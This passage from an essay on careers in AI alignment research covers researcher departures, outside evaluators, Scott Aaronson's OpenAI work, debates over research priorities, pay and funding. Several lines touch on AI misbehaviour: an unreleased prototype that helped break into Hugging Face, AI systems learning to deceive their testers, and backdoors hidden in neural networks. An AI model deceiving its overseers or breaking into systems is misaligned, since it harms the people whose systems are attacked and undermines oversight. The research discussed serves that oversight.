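Some people who left OpenAI explained what outweighed these reasons for them. In 2024 several senior members of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, left over a lack of support. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly didn't get it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. William Saunders, who also left, said the culture made thorough safety testing difficult. A policy researcher who resigned around the end of that year told colleagues that they no longer saw a place at OpenAI for the work they wanted to do.

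These departures are the most useful for someone considering a safety team, because they involve a broken promise that she could ask about. She can find out how much computing power the team received last year and who can take it away.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He gave no specific example, which makes his resignation harder to interpret.

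Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew the most attention. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake.

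In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected racing to eventually force it to cut corners. He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Giving up money makes his sincerity more credible, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is accurate.

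Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The two men seem to agree on the main facts. The obvious difference between them is that Coxon's job was to make models more capable and Hubinger's is to align them, so a person can think that both made the right choice.

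Newspapers cover dramatic resignations and rarely cover people who stay or leave quietly, so this list can't show how common disillusionment is. People also leave for very different places. Leike went to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Jade Leung, who led governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours tells company employees that their rare expertise and influence may soon disappear, which is a reason to plan the next job before resigning. It also advises them to keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to leave.

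### Working for an outside evaluator

Someone who wants to study dangerous models without working for the company that builds them can join an outside evaluator. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research develop tests for dangerous abilities, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also hire researchers. 80,000 Hours lists all three among its top alternatives to an AI company. The forum post, which advises against every job at the leading companies, also suggests METR and Apollo Research.

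This answers several of the objections to joining a company, because the evaluator has a different employer and her job isn't to improve the product. It doesn't remove the worry about speeding up AI, because, as the post points out, a company can use even a test of dangerous abilities as a target for making its models more marketable.

The main disadvantage of working outside an AI company is limited access. An outsider can test an unreleased model, such as the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, only if the company allows it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by placing staff inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, but their independence then depends on the terms. An applicant for such a job should ask what she would be able to see, whether the company can cut or delay her reports, and who can end the arrangement.

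An evaluator can also find a problem but lack the authority to make anyone fix it. The work suits people who like testing systems and are comfortable arguing with those who built them, but it would frustrate someone who mainly wants to invent new alignment methods. Company experience could help someone get one of these jobs, but 80,000 Hours warns that independent evaluators may be wary of applicants who still own shares in a company they would assess. Someone who hopes to move from a company to an evaluator should therefore find out before joining the company whether she will be able to sell her shares.

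## Declining because no problem fits or the research seems unpromising

Some established scientists who accept that advanced AI could be dangerous, and who could get a post or a grant to work on it, still decline because they don't see any alignment research they could usefully do. They aren't postponing, and they haven't found another way to help.

People who accept that the risk from AI is serious but decline to work on alignment often can't find a well-posed question, meaning one precise enough for experts to agree on whether an answer is right. "How do we make a superintelligent system do what we want?" matters a great deal, but a mathematician can't start proving things about it. Some scientists choose problems out of curiosity and know from experience that they do poor work when they act out of duty. Others have read the research and doubt that much of it will help with systems far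 stronger than today's. More arguments that the risk is serious probably won't change these people's minds.

### Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson stayed away from alignment for about 15 years and then changed his mind in public, so his reasons are unusually well documented. He is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing and on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. He had known since around 2005 about the people who worried about AI, but even if they were right, he couldn't see what they wanted him to do about it.

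He explained this more fully in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. He thinks a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something besides their own judgment to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had its theory for decades before anyone could run an interesting experiment. Deep learning has almost no theory that explains its success, but people can try things and see what works. For a long time alignment had neither a clear theory nor data, and its arguments about all-powerful minds reminded him of theology. The secrecy some alignment researchers favoured also put him off.

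In 2022, readers of his blog asked what would get him to work on alignment. He said he would need a technical question, even a small one, that interested him, that he might be able to answer, and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on things because he felt he should. When another reader asked about money, he said that money wasn't his motive, but that about $500,000 could be enough to justify a year's leave to his family. Even then, some team would need to have interesting problems to which he could contribute.

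Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious. Weeks later, in June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he would spend a year at the company working on the theory of AI safety. This was a much smaller step than changing careers, since he would work mostly from home in Texas, keep 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and students, and then return to full-time academic work.

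Aaronson had changed his mind for two reasons. First, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 made worrying about AI seem prudent rather than like science fiction, and they gave researchers something to test ideas on. Second, a mathematical theory was beginning to emerge, much of it due to Paul Christiano, a former student of his who had left quantum computing for AI safety. The safety researchers Aaronson met were more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. They asked him about results such as IP = PSPACE, which shows that a computer with limited time can check answers to problems far too hard for it to solve by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. That sounds a lot like a person supervising a superhuman AI. Aaronson thought such theorems might help on some level but needed much more work.

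Aaronson also admitted that he had waited partly for the subject to become respectable. He argued that hardly any research programme succeeds for decades against the scientific mainstream, so the best time to join a fringe subject is when you can see how it will become mainstream. He allowed that this might be self-serving. It may well be good advice for one scientist, but it can't work for everyone, since Aaronson would have had no theory to join if Christiano hadn't gone first.

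Aaronson started at OpenAI without a problem. He had three candidates:

- How can a system learn when a single wrong experiment might be fatal?
- What counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how hard is it to find one?
- How can a weaker agent check the work of a stronger one?

The last is closest to his own field. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, and complexity theorists believe that for some problems the gap is exponential. In machine learning, recognising a good picture of a cat is also easier than making one, but by much less. He wanted to know how far a debate between two AIs could widen that gap.

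Aaronson's most concrete project was watermarking. A language model usually picks each word partly at random. A watermarking scheme makes those picks with a secret key, so the text reads normally but someone with the key can tell that the model wrote it. The problem was well posed, and he found a solution. He told a reader of his 2025 post *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that OpenAI never deployed it, partly for fear of losing customers. Google DeepMind deployed a very similar scheme, though people had to apply for access to the detection tool. Aaronson had warned in the interview that a safety measure helps only to the extent that developers are willing to use it.

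Watermarking also deals with misuse of today's models, which differs from the problem that worries most alignment researchers. Filan raised this with Aaronson, saying that the frightening problems might appear only in systems clever enough to deceive their testers. Aaronson replied that he expects AI to get better at deception gradually, as it did at mathematics, so researchers will see clumsy attempts before dangerous ones. He thought we would probably be doomed anyway if the ability arrived all at once. His reasoning resembles Rohin Shah's case for working on current models and depends on the same forecast of gradual improvement.

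He stayed for two years instead of one, and by May 2024, as the second year was ending, both of the people who had recruited him had resigned from OpenAI. In *Openness on OpenAI* he wrote that he had mostly avoided the subject for 15 years and that this "now seems like a huge mistake". He had found several problems in complexity theory that bear on AI safety and meant to move some of his academic work towards them. But he expected to remain an academic first, and never wanted a job in which he had to speak for an organisation or censor himself about his main research.

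In 2025 Aaronson got funding to pursue alignment research in his own way. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years, recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That is $550,000 a year, close to the figure he had once named for his family, but it funds a group of students and postdocs. They study how to interpret neural networks, how someone could hide a backdoor in one, and how models behave on data unlike their training data. Aaronson also wants the group to act as a "consulting shop" to which anyone in alignment can bring a problem in theoretical computer science. He expects theory to matter less than experiment, but he is pursuing it anyway because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, argued when Aaronson joined the company that in safety it isn't enough to say that you tried something and it worked.

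So a scientist who sees no suitable problem today may see one a few years later and regret having waited. But Aaronson is a famous researcher with a popular blog, and someone who could offer him a job happened to read the comments. A less visible physicist who feels the same way may never mention it to anyone who could help.

### How physicists and engineers reacted

Around the time of Aaronson's exchange with his readers, a LessWrong user asked why people who cared about alignment weren't introducing their most impressive acquaintances to it. Several people who had tried described what happened.

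One person raised AI alignment with physicists at every opportunity. Some found it interesting but too hypothetical, since it depended on guesses about how advanced AI would work. Others were concerned but preferred to do physics, or found it depressing and already had climate change to worry about. The only ones who took any steps towards the field had already been involved with LessWrong or effective altruism. The person who raised it suspected that some of the answers were just polite ways to end the conversation.

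A former medical AI researcher at a large technology company said that colleagues socially punished talk of alignment unless it was relevant to the team's immediate work. The team believed it was saving lives, so bringing up a more important problem seemed distracting and rude. The researcher conceded that the harshest reactions described came mostly from online spaces and that those at work were subtler. A student said that most of their friends in mathematics PhDs, start-ups and financial trading were too committed to their plans to consider another. The traders were the most open to switching, because they enjoyed the challenge of their work but eventually wanted to do something more fulfilling.

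These are a few anecdotes from people who already believed in the cause and were guessing at what others thought. They also predate ChatGPT. Far fewer physicists would now call the whole subject hypothetical, though many presumably still prefer to work on physics.

Someone in the discussion asked whether a list of open problems written to interest clever people would help. Someone else replied that it would be extremely valuable, but that nobody yet knew what the well-defined questions were.

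### Who suits an unsettled field

Researchers call a field like this pre-paradigmatic, because the people working in it haven't agreed on its central questions or on what would count as an answer. A newcomer has to work out what the problem is, whereas a good newcomer to a mature field can take a known open problem, apply known methods, and rely on other experts to say whether the result is right.

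When a reader asked Aaronson about the computational complexity of aligning one agent with another, he answered that most of the difficulty lies in defining what it means to align them, and that a proper answer would be a whole subfield of computer science. He made a related point after two years at OpenAI, writing that requests to formalise a vague idea are "a dime a dozen", while people much more rarely come with the idea already formalised and a conjecture to prove or disprove.

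A person can be superb at proving conjectures but poor at finding the right definitions. One participant in the 2022 discussion thought that most highly impressive people in mainstream science had mastered the first skill but not the second. If so, a brilliant record in an established field is weaker evidence of fit for alignment theory than it looks, and some people who decline are judging themselves correctly. Another forum user said that research in an unsettled field requires, among other things, originality, independent judgement about what makes sense, and a willingness to stay confused for a long time. Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions.

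Few employers or funders will pay for years of confusion, because from outside it looks the same as making no progress. A tenured professor can risk those years much more easily than a newcomer on a six-month grant, which gives established scientists in particular a reason to consider the work.

Curiosity may even be an advantage. A commenter in the 2022 discussion argued that when nobody can easily measure whether research helps, people who join for the salary may drift into work that only looks important. Someone fascinated by the problem has less reason to pretend. A scientist who won't work out of duty can therefore still be a reasonable candidate, as long as some part of the problem interests her.

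Some parts of alignment are more settled than others. Even in 2022, one participant had a list of concrete experiments that any competent machine-learning researcher could run on how neural networks divide into modules. An experimentalist who looked at the field years ago and found only philosophy has good reason to look again, as Alex Irpan did, but a pure mathematician may still have trouble finding a question to work on.

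### Wentworth's complaint about easy problems

The theorist John Wentworth had hoped that the alignment field would mature by agreeing on the right questions. In late 2024 he wrote that this hope was basically dead. In his view, most of the field had settled on questions because they were easy. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

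He blames selection more than stupidity. Suppose Alice and Bob both enter the field with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small results. He and his funders feel he is making progress, so he stays. If this happens many times, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not debate will ever help.

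Wentworth thinks individuals also flinch from hard problems. A third researcher, Carol, realises that tampered sensors would hide the failures she needs to learn from. She briefly wonders whether she could do without reliable sensor feedback, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She comes up with her reasons afterwards, and if somebody refutes them, she will find others.

His remedy is to recruit people with more technical knowledge, at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't insist on the degree and has only a bachelor's himself. In his experience, such people see places to start on the hard problems because they know many mathematical tools and can try one that worked on something similar. He blames the shortage on university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks have mostly brought in ordinary science undergraduates. He would also like the recruits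 to form their own community, away from the existing field's incentives.

Parts of Wentworth's argument are shaky. Somebody at MATS replied that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes were undergraduates and that about half were working professionals. Another commenter asked whether anyone had checked what physics postdocs do when they are given the hard problems. Wentworth's evidence was mainly his own experience and the attendees at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. One of the conference's organisers was flattered by the praise but thought the blanket dismissal of other research was silly. He or she called work on debate vitally important.

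The best reply is one commenter's argument that interpretability might now be in the position that scaling up neural networks was in when GPT-2 came out. For years, some specialists in language and vision had said that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so making them bigger wasn't progress towards real intelligence. Almost nobody noticed an important early paper on how models improve with size. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and it was unclear whether a program that wrote a passable article about unicorns was a first step towards general intelligence or just an amusement. Yet scaling up worked far better than the critics expected.

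Wentworth answered that most work being bad is normal and doesn't bother him, but that in alignment the bad work is what catches on. He would ask whether a result will still matter once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. He then agreed that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. This is a large concession, because it makes his objection to interpretability about a lack of time rather than about working on the wrong problem.

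Another critic pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard. Christiano published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of why alignment is difficult. Someone who insists on tackling a supposedly hard problem can therefore spend years on one that turns out not to matter. The critic guessed that such stubbornness had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting.

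Wentworth also states a limit of his selection story. The field would fill up with tractable work whether or not the tractable problems were the right ones, so the story explains what people work on but doesn't show that the work is useless. In a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson told people to start where they can make progress, which is almost exactly what Wentworth complains about. Which of them is right depends on whether results from today's systems will carry over to much stronger ones. The same question divides people over who counts as working on alignment.

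Neither position helps a scientist much in choosing what to do next. A physics PhD student replied to Wentworth that they thought AI was going to kill everyone, had a record of learning whatever a project needed, and saw no option except applying to MATS, which might lead straight to streetlighting. One person told the student to go, since even a useless project would put them among people who argue about priorities, and physics wasn't helping alignment anyway. Another said the programme would use up the student's energy and surround them with people doing easier things, and advised thinking about the problem from scratch on $30,000 a year instead. In its reply, MATS defended its mentoring but agreed that people need one or two years of funding to explore before they start writing grant applications.

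### Giving theorists something to work on

Two recent efforts try to make alignment easier for people like Aaronson to enter. The first is a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, which launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. Other backers later joined, including OpenAI with about £5.6 million. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000. According to OpenAI, the subjects include complexity theory, economic theory and game theory.

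For an established scientist, the other terms may matter as much as the money. Researchers can stay in their own departments, get computing power that few universities could provide, and discuss their ideas with someone who knows alignment well. This might have suited Aaronson in 2022 better than a job at an AI company. But applications have closed, and the institute thinks a similar round in 2026 is unlikely. It has announced who got grants but no findings, so nobody can yet say whether the money produced good alignment research or ordinary theory presented as alignment work.

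The second effort is Sequent, one of the few groups that *PSA* counted as working directly on superintelligent alignment. People from the institute's alignment team founded it in June 2026 with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn, as Clark (2026) reported in his newsletter *Import AI 461*. It is now called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate at OpenAI, leads it. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up tenure in pure mathematics for this kind of research.

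Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that a system which behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. One approach is to prove that a training method, given enough data and training time, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms. The founders don't expect to prove this for neural networks, so they would make assumptions about the training process and then try to make real training match them as closely as they can. The value of the theorems will depend on how close that match is.

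They also expect researchers in one area to produce questions for another. A game theorist might show that honesty is the best strategy in a debate between AIs, for instance, but that result is useless if ordinary training never arrives at the strategy, so someone who studies learning has to find out whether it does. Work on explaining neural networks has already produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists from outside alignment might settle, which are the kind of ready-made problem Aaronson found so rare.

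Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution is recruiting theorists, but it has no results yet, and its founders say that every one of their bets could fail. It doesn't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so the physics student could join only if they already need little supervision. Resolution admits that it may also make things harder for people who need mentoring by competing for the few experienced researchers who could lead other groups.

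AI is quickly learning to answer the kind of neat questions that some theorists want alignment to have before they work on it. Resolution was founded partly because AI models had begun to do mathematical research, and had even disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Models do best when somebody has already stated the problem clearly. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and in mid-2026 they thought the best human researchers still had much better judgement about what to work on. If they are right, a mathematician may be more useful to alignment now, while the questions are still vague, than after someone has made them precise.

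## Pay, grants, location, family and morale

Many people accept the case for alignment research, have a problem they would like to work on, and still don't start. Some can't see how to cover the rent, some have families that won't move to Berkeley, and some have been rejected so often that they doubt their ability. Most evidence about them comes from forum posts by people already close to the field. Nobody seems to have surveyed those who considered alignment research and declined, so there is far more evidence about people who tried and got stuck than about people who never tried.

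### What the work pays

AI companies pay alignment researchers very well. OpenAI's 2026 job posting *Researcher, Alignment* lists a salary of $295,000 to $500,000 plus shares, and its postings *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) list similar ranges. Other firms may pay a good engineer about as much. The job board that carries Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) gives a median of $300,000 for 89 research engineer jobs. Those are all AI jobs, so an ordinary software developer probably earns a good deal less.

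Nonprofits usually offer less than the companies. Kairos (2026), which runs training programmes for the field, published pay ranges for ten new jobs, none in research. Some nonprofits pay engineers well, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) mentions one offering $250,000 to $350,000. Independent researchers often live on much less. Richard Möhn, a software developer in Japan who wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), settled on $5,000 a month, from which he paid his social insurance and saved for gaps between grants.

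| Work | Pay per year, before any shares | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment science at Anthropic | $280,000–$625,000 | Early 2025 |
| Alignment science at Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000 | March 2026 |
| Four safety research jobs at OpenAI | $250,000–$500,000 | 2025–26 |
| Research engineers on one AI job board | $300,000 (median) | 2026 |
| Senior staff at Kairos | $140,000–$195,000, or up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area | 2026 |
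| Generalists at Kairos | $105,000–$145,000, or up to $200,000 in the Bay Area | 2026 |
| Möhn's independent research | $60,000 | 2019 |

An engineer earning $300,000 could join a company's safety team without a pay cut. She would lose about half her salary in a generalist job at Kairos that paid $145,000, and four-fifths if she lived on what Möhn did. Universities pay postdocs far less than the companies pay their researchers, so a postdoc might well get a raise by taking the Kairos job. Low pay therefore mostly deters people who already earn a lot, and many of them are the experienced people that those in the field say it lacks.

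Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that high pay makes it harder to keep employees who care about the mission. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy.

### Living on a transition grant

A career-transition grant covers a person's living costs while they retrain, try out research or look for a job in the field. Coefficient Giving handed its programme of these grants over to BlueDot in September 2026.

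BlueDot's grants for career transitions range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to its *Career Transition Grants*. The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about two weeks. It looks for applicants who have already done something relevant, such as a piece of research. It pays only for full-time transitions, so recipients can't keep a part-time job as a fallback. They send weekly updates and regularly discuss with BlueDot whether to continue, change or narrow their plans. Recipients who get a full-time job return any unspent money.

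BlueDot agrees the length of each grant with the recipient. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which describes the programme BlueDot took over, gives examples ranging from three months for a software engineer studying for security certificates to a year for a professor on sabbatical. BlueDot has made 84 grants so far, totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. That amount would last a year for someone who spends $5,000 a month, but just over four months for a parent in San Francisco who spends $15,000.

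A Coefficient Giving grant let Alexandra Souly leave a software job at Microsoft and take a master's degree in machine learning. She now looks for signs of misalignment in advanced models at Britain's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software start-up, got a grant for three to six months of retraining. While retraining, he found an internship at SecureBio, which then hired him to test what AI models can do in biology. Coefficient Giving chose which stories to publish, so they don't show how often a grant leads to a job. Cai thought his move would have taken several months longer without the money, so the grant helped him, but it seems he would have made the move anyway.

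The change of management has also narrowed who can get this money. Coefficient Giving accepted applicants from any country and paid for degrees. BlueDot generally won't fund a master's or a PhD, so it might well turn down Souly's plan today. It also can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

### Where the money comes from

Manifund keeps a running list of the field's main funders. Its figures are best guesses and count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

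| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
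| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 total and will probably provide about 54% of the 2026 total. Much of that drop in share depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants in this area and had no way for AI safety researchers to apply.

The field also depends on one couple more than the percentages suggest. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Applicants whom Coefficient Giving turns down can therefore try these three other funders, but they would still be asking, in part, for the same couple's money.

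Some of the new money pays to bring more people into the field. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, one of its largest field-building commitments. Kairos runs a large research training programme called SPAR, supports university groups and holds workshops. It had three staff in January 2026 and expects 18 by the end of the year. It has identified around 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes. It estimates that its most promising participants now start having an impact within five to nine months, where it used to assume one to three years. Kairos thinks this is mainly because of urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain quickly. But they will need jobs afterwards, and Kairos will create few beyond its own vacancies until it opens an incubator for new organisations in 2027.

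Anthropic's stock-market listing could bring in far more. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive some of this money, and a historian of philanthropy told the reporter that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. If the founders spread their pledge over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, that would provide $560 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026. However, the one-tenth share is a made-up figure, and the stock could fall.

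So far, fame hasn't brought the field much money from new donors, as an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted. Donations from Anthropic's shareholders would also put some researchers in an awkward position, because those who study the company's failures could be funded by people whose wealth depends on its success. Astralis already refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

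### Why individual posts are still insecure

Total giving may more than triple in 2026, but a person living on a grant can't count on much of it. Coefficient Giving's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, which suits organisations better than individuals. It finds most recipients through its own research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving closed one open call for proposals to give its few grantmakers more time to set up new projects.

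Many independent researchers used to rely on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026, a year of record giving. Its managers decided to distribute most of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, according to LTFF. EA Funds launched a replacement because it expects a lot of money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. The new fund supports individuals, typically with $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, but nearly three months after its launch it had not publicly listed any grants.

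Even a successful applicant soon has to apply again. Suppose a researcher has a six-month grant. The new fund aims to reply within six to eight weeks and has warned of delays, so she has to ask for more money by about the fourth month, with whatever results she has by then. If she wants a job instead, hiring could take eight months, as it did for one experienced professional. If she applied three months into the grant, she would have five months without an income and, at $5,000 a month, would need $25,000 in savings.

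Funders can also disappear or change their minds. In autumn 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for one independent researcher three days after announcing it, because it objected to his public statements. In November 2022 the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a large source of AI safety grants. In a reply to the LessWrong post *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, written that month, someone worried that a student who couldn't find an alignment job during the shortage might take one at a big technology company and never come back.

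### Möhn's four years

Möhn started in 2016 as a research student in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, with a bachelor's degree in computer science. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote research software that he hoped would persuade an organisation to hire him. Paul Christiano then paid for nine months of research between January 2019 and January 2020. When that money ran out, two funds rejected Möhn's applications. AI Safety Camp, a research programme in Toronto, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise his living expenses for the programme and gave up in March 2020.

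Möhn describes a circular problem. People need money to have time to do research and meet people, but funders want to see results and hear from someone they trust before they give any. Living in Kagoshima made this harder for him, because he didn't meet alignment researchers in everyday life and missed the best events. He had family reasons for not wanting to move.

He blames himself more than the funders. He had tried from the beginning to produce results and get hired, when he should have spent two years learning machine learning. He studied the basics three times, and kept starting from scratch because he jumped between projects. A single job application could take him a week. He told readers of the post that a patient mentor with time for a weekly call would have helped most, because the mentor would have noticed the gap in his knowledge. He thought he would probably have carried on with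 more funding, but without that mentor he might have spent it making the same mistakes.

Someone like Möhn has more options now. BlueDot answers quickly, and Kairos hires people who work remotely. People who leave the field can also come back. One reader told him they had decided around 2005 that they weren't cut out for alignment, become a software engineer, and returned in 2017 to do alignment research as an unpaid hobby.

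### A weak passport and a year without an offer

A writer in Southeast Asia with a physics degree wanted to try independent alignment research but had a passport that made it very hard to get to Berkeley. The surest route was to spend two or three years on a master's degree, use it to get residency in Canada, and visit California from there. The writer thought AI was advancing too fast for that to be a good use of the time. They also expected that being stuck far away for another five years would at least halve their impact, because much of research happens in conversation and outsiders see only the finished arguments. (They hoped that distance might at least keep them from copying everyone else's ideas.)

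Another person quit a job in 2017 to study machine learning. They followed a curriculum Amodei had outlined on a podcast and checked the plan with several people, including an adviser at 80,000 Hours. After a year, none of the AI safety organisations they had applied to had made them an offer, and they were too burned out to try for an ordinary machine-learning job. They went back to web development and consider the year one of their failures.

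When someone about to do the same asked for advice, this person suggested applying for funding early, not using up savings, and finding other people to study with. The person would go back to paid work after four to six months unless somebody was excited about their progress. They also recommended spending part of the time on something unrelated, since taking up dance had done more for their health than anything else.

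Both this person and Möhn aimed mainly at AI safety organisations. A reader told Möhn that working an ordinary machine-learning job for a year or two would probably have reduced his impact only slightly, and Möhn agreed. It would also have given him a salary and colleagues who could correct him. The best lesson from the two accounts seems to be that such a job is worth taking, though this is easier in a city with machine-learning jobs.

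### Experienced professionals who tried to switch

For the 2026 study in which 13 professionals called AI safety their most complicated career change, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced people who had entered the field or were trying to, and to seven people who ran organisations or helped them recruit. The interviewers then sorted the answers by theme, mostly by hand.

At least three of the 18 had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three had obtained a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and three said they could afford the attempt but knew others who couldn't. Seven could no longer justify carrying on. One said the field has "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand".

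Many of the complaints were about hiring. The eight-month process had eight stages and two work tests, for a job managing a small team. Some employers wanted candidates to come in for several days, which is hard for people who need a visa or time off from their current job. Nine interviewees didn't know which of their achievements would count. Five people on the hiring side said questions meant to test a candidate's values tended to reward familiarity with the community, such as attending its events or knowing its vocabulary. Five of the professionals eventually started their own projects.

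Most of these professionals came to the study through an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems with hiring, so they were probably more frustrated than average. Many of them also wanted jobs outside research. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions*, based on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior people, also describes common struggles and negative emotions. So these difficulties aren't limited to readers of one article, although any big career change would cause some of them.

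Moving into AI safety can take a lot of time and money, as one man's case shows. A 57-year-old urban-planning consultant had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, meetings and applications by the end of 2024. After 50 rejections, he became operations director at MATS in June 2025. He thought his core skills had hardly changed, but he now knew the field and had people in it who could vouch for him. He credited his family's support, his savings and having no deadline. Few people with young children and no savings could have kept going that long.

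Fellowships don't solve this for older people. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, argues that it is unreasonable to ask someone established to give up a job and take a huge pay cut for a three-month programme with no guarantee of work afterwards. It suggests inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, offering grants to those who decide to switch, and helping them find a team or a co-founder. A commenter liked the present hurdles because they select for commitment, but conceded that family obligations would stop even some committed people. This weakens the case for the hurdles a lot, because three months on low pay also tests how much a person has saved and how many people depend on them.

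### Being told you aren't good enough

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, written by someone who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment, objects to advice that people below a certain level of research ability should do something else. It argues that nobody can judge a person's potential with much confidence after one year, and that a community will burn people out if it keeps hinting that they aren't good enough and can't improve.

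The replies included good evidence on both sides. One person had been below the supposed line, wished they had given up sooner, and was now happy in a relaxed, well-paid machine-learning job. Another had studied mathematics and computer science for two hours a day for almost seven months before going to a workshop in 2015, where a senior member of the community told them they probably weren't smart enough for alignment. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and two years later the one who had discouraged them admitted to being wrong. A rule of telling doubtful people to leave would have helped the first person and harmed the second.

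Some commenters defended selection, arguing that medicine turns away weak candidates at every stage and that bad alignment research can do harm. If a few exceptional people produce most of the value and nobody knows how to train more of them, it makes sense to search for them. Another commenter replied that people in other selective fields are rarely this blunt, and guessed that such bluntness leads too many newcomers to rule themselves out.

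It is also hard to tell early on who is good at alignment research. One commenter had heard from several researchers that six months of work is too little to judge by, and that one or two years is more realistic. Many transition grants end before then, so funders have to decide whether to renew them without good evidence. A researcher whose grant isn't renewed may mistake the funder's guess about her ability for a firm judgment.

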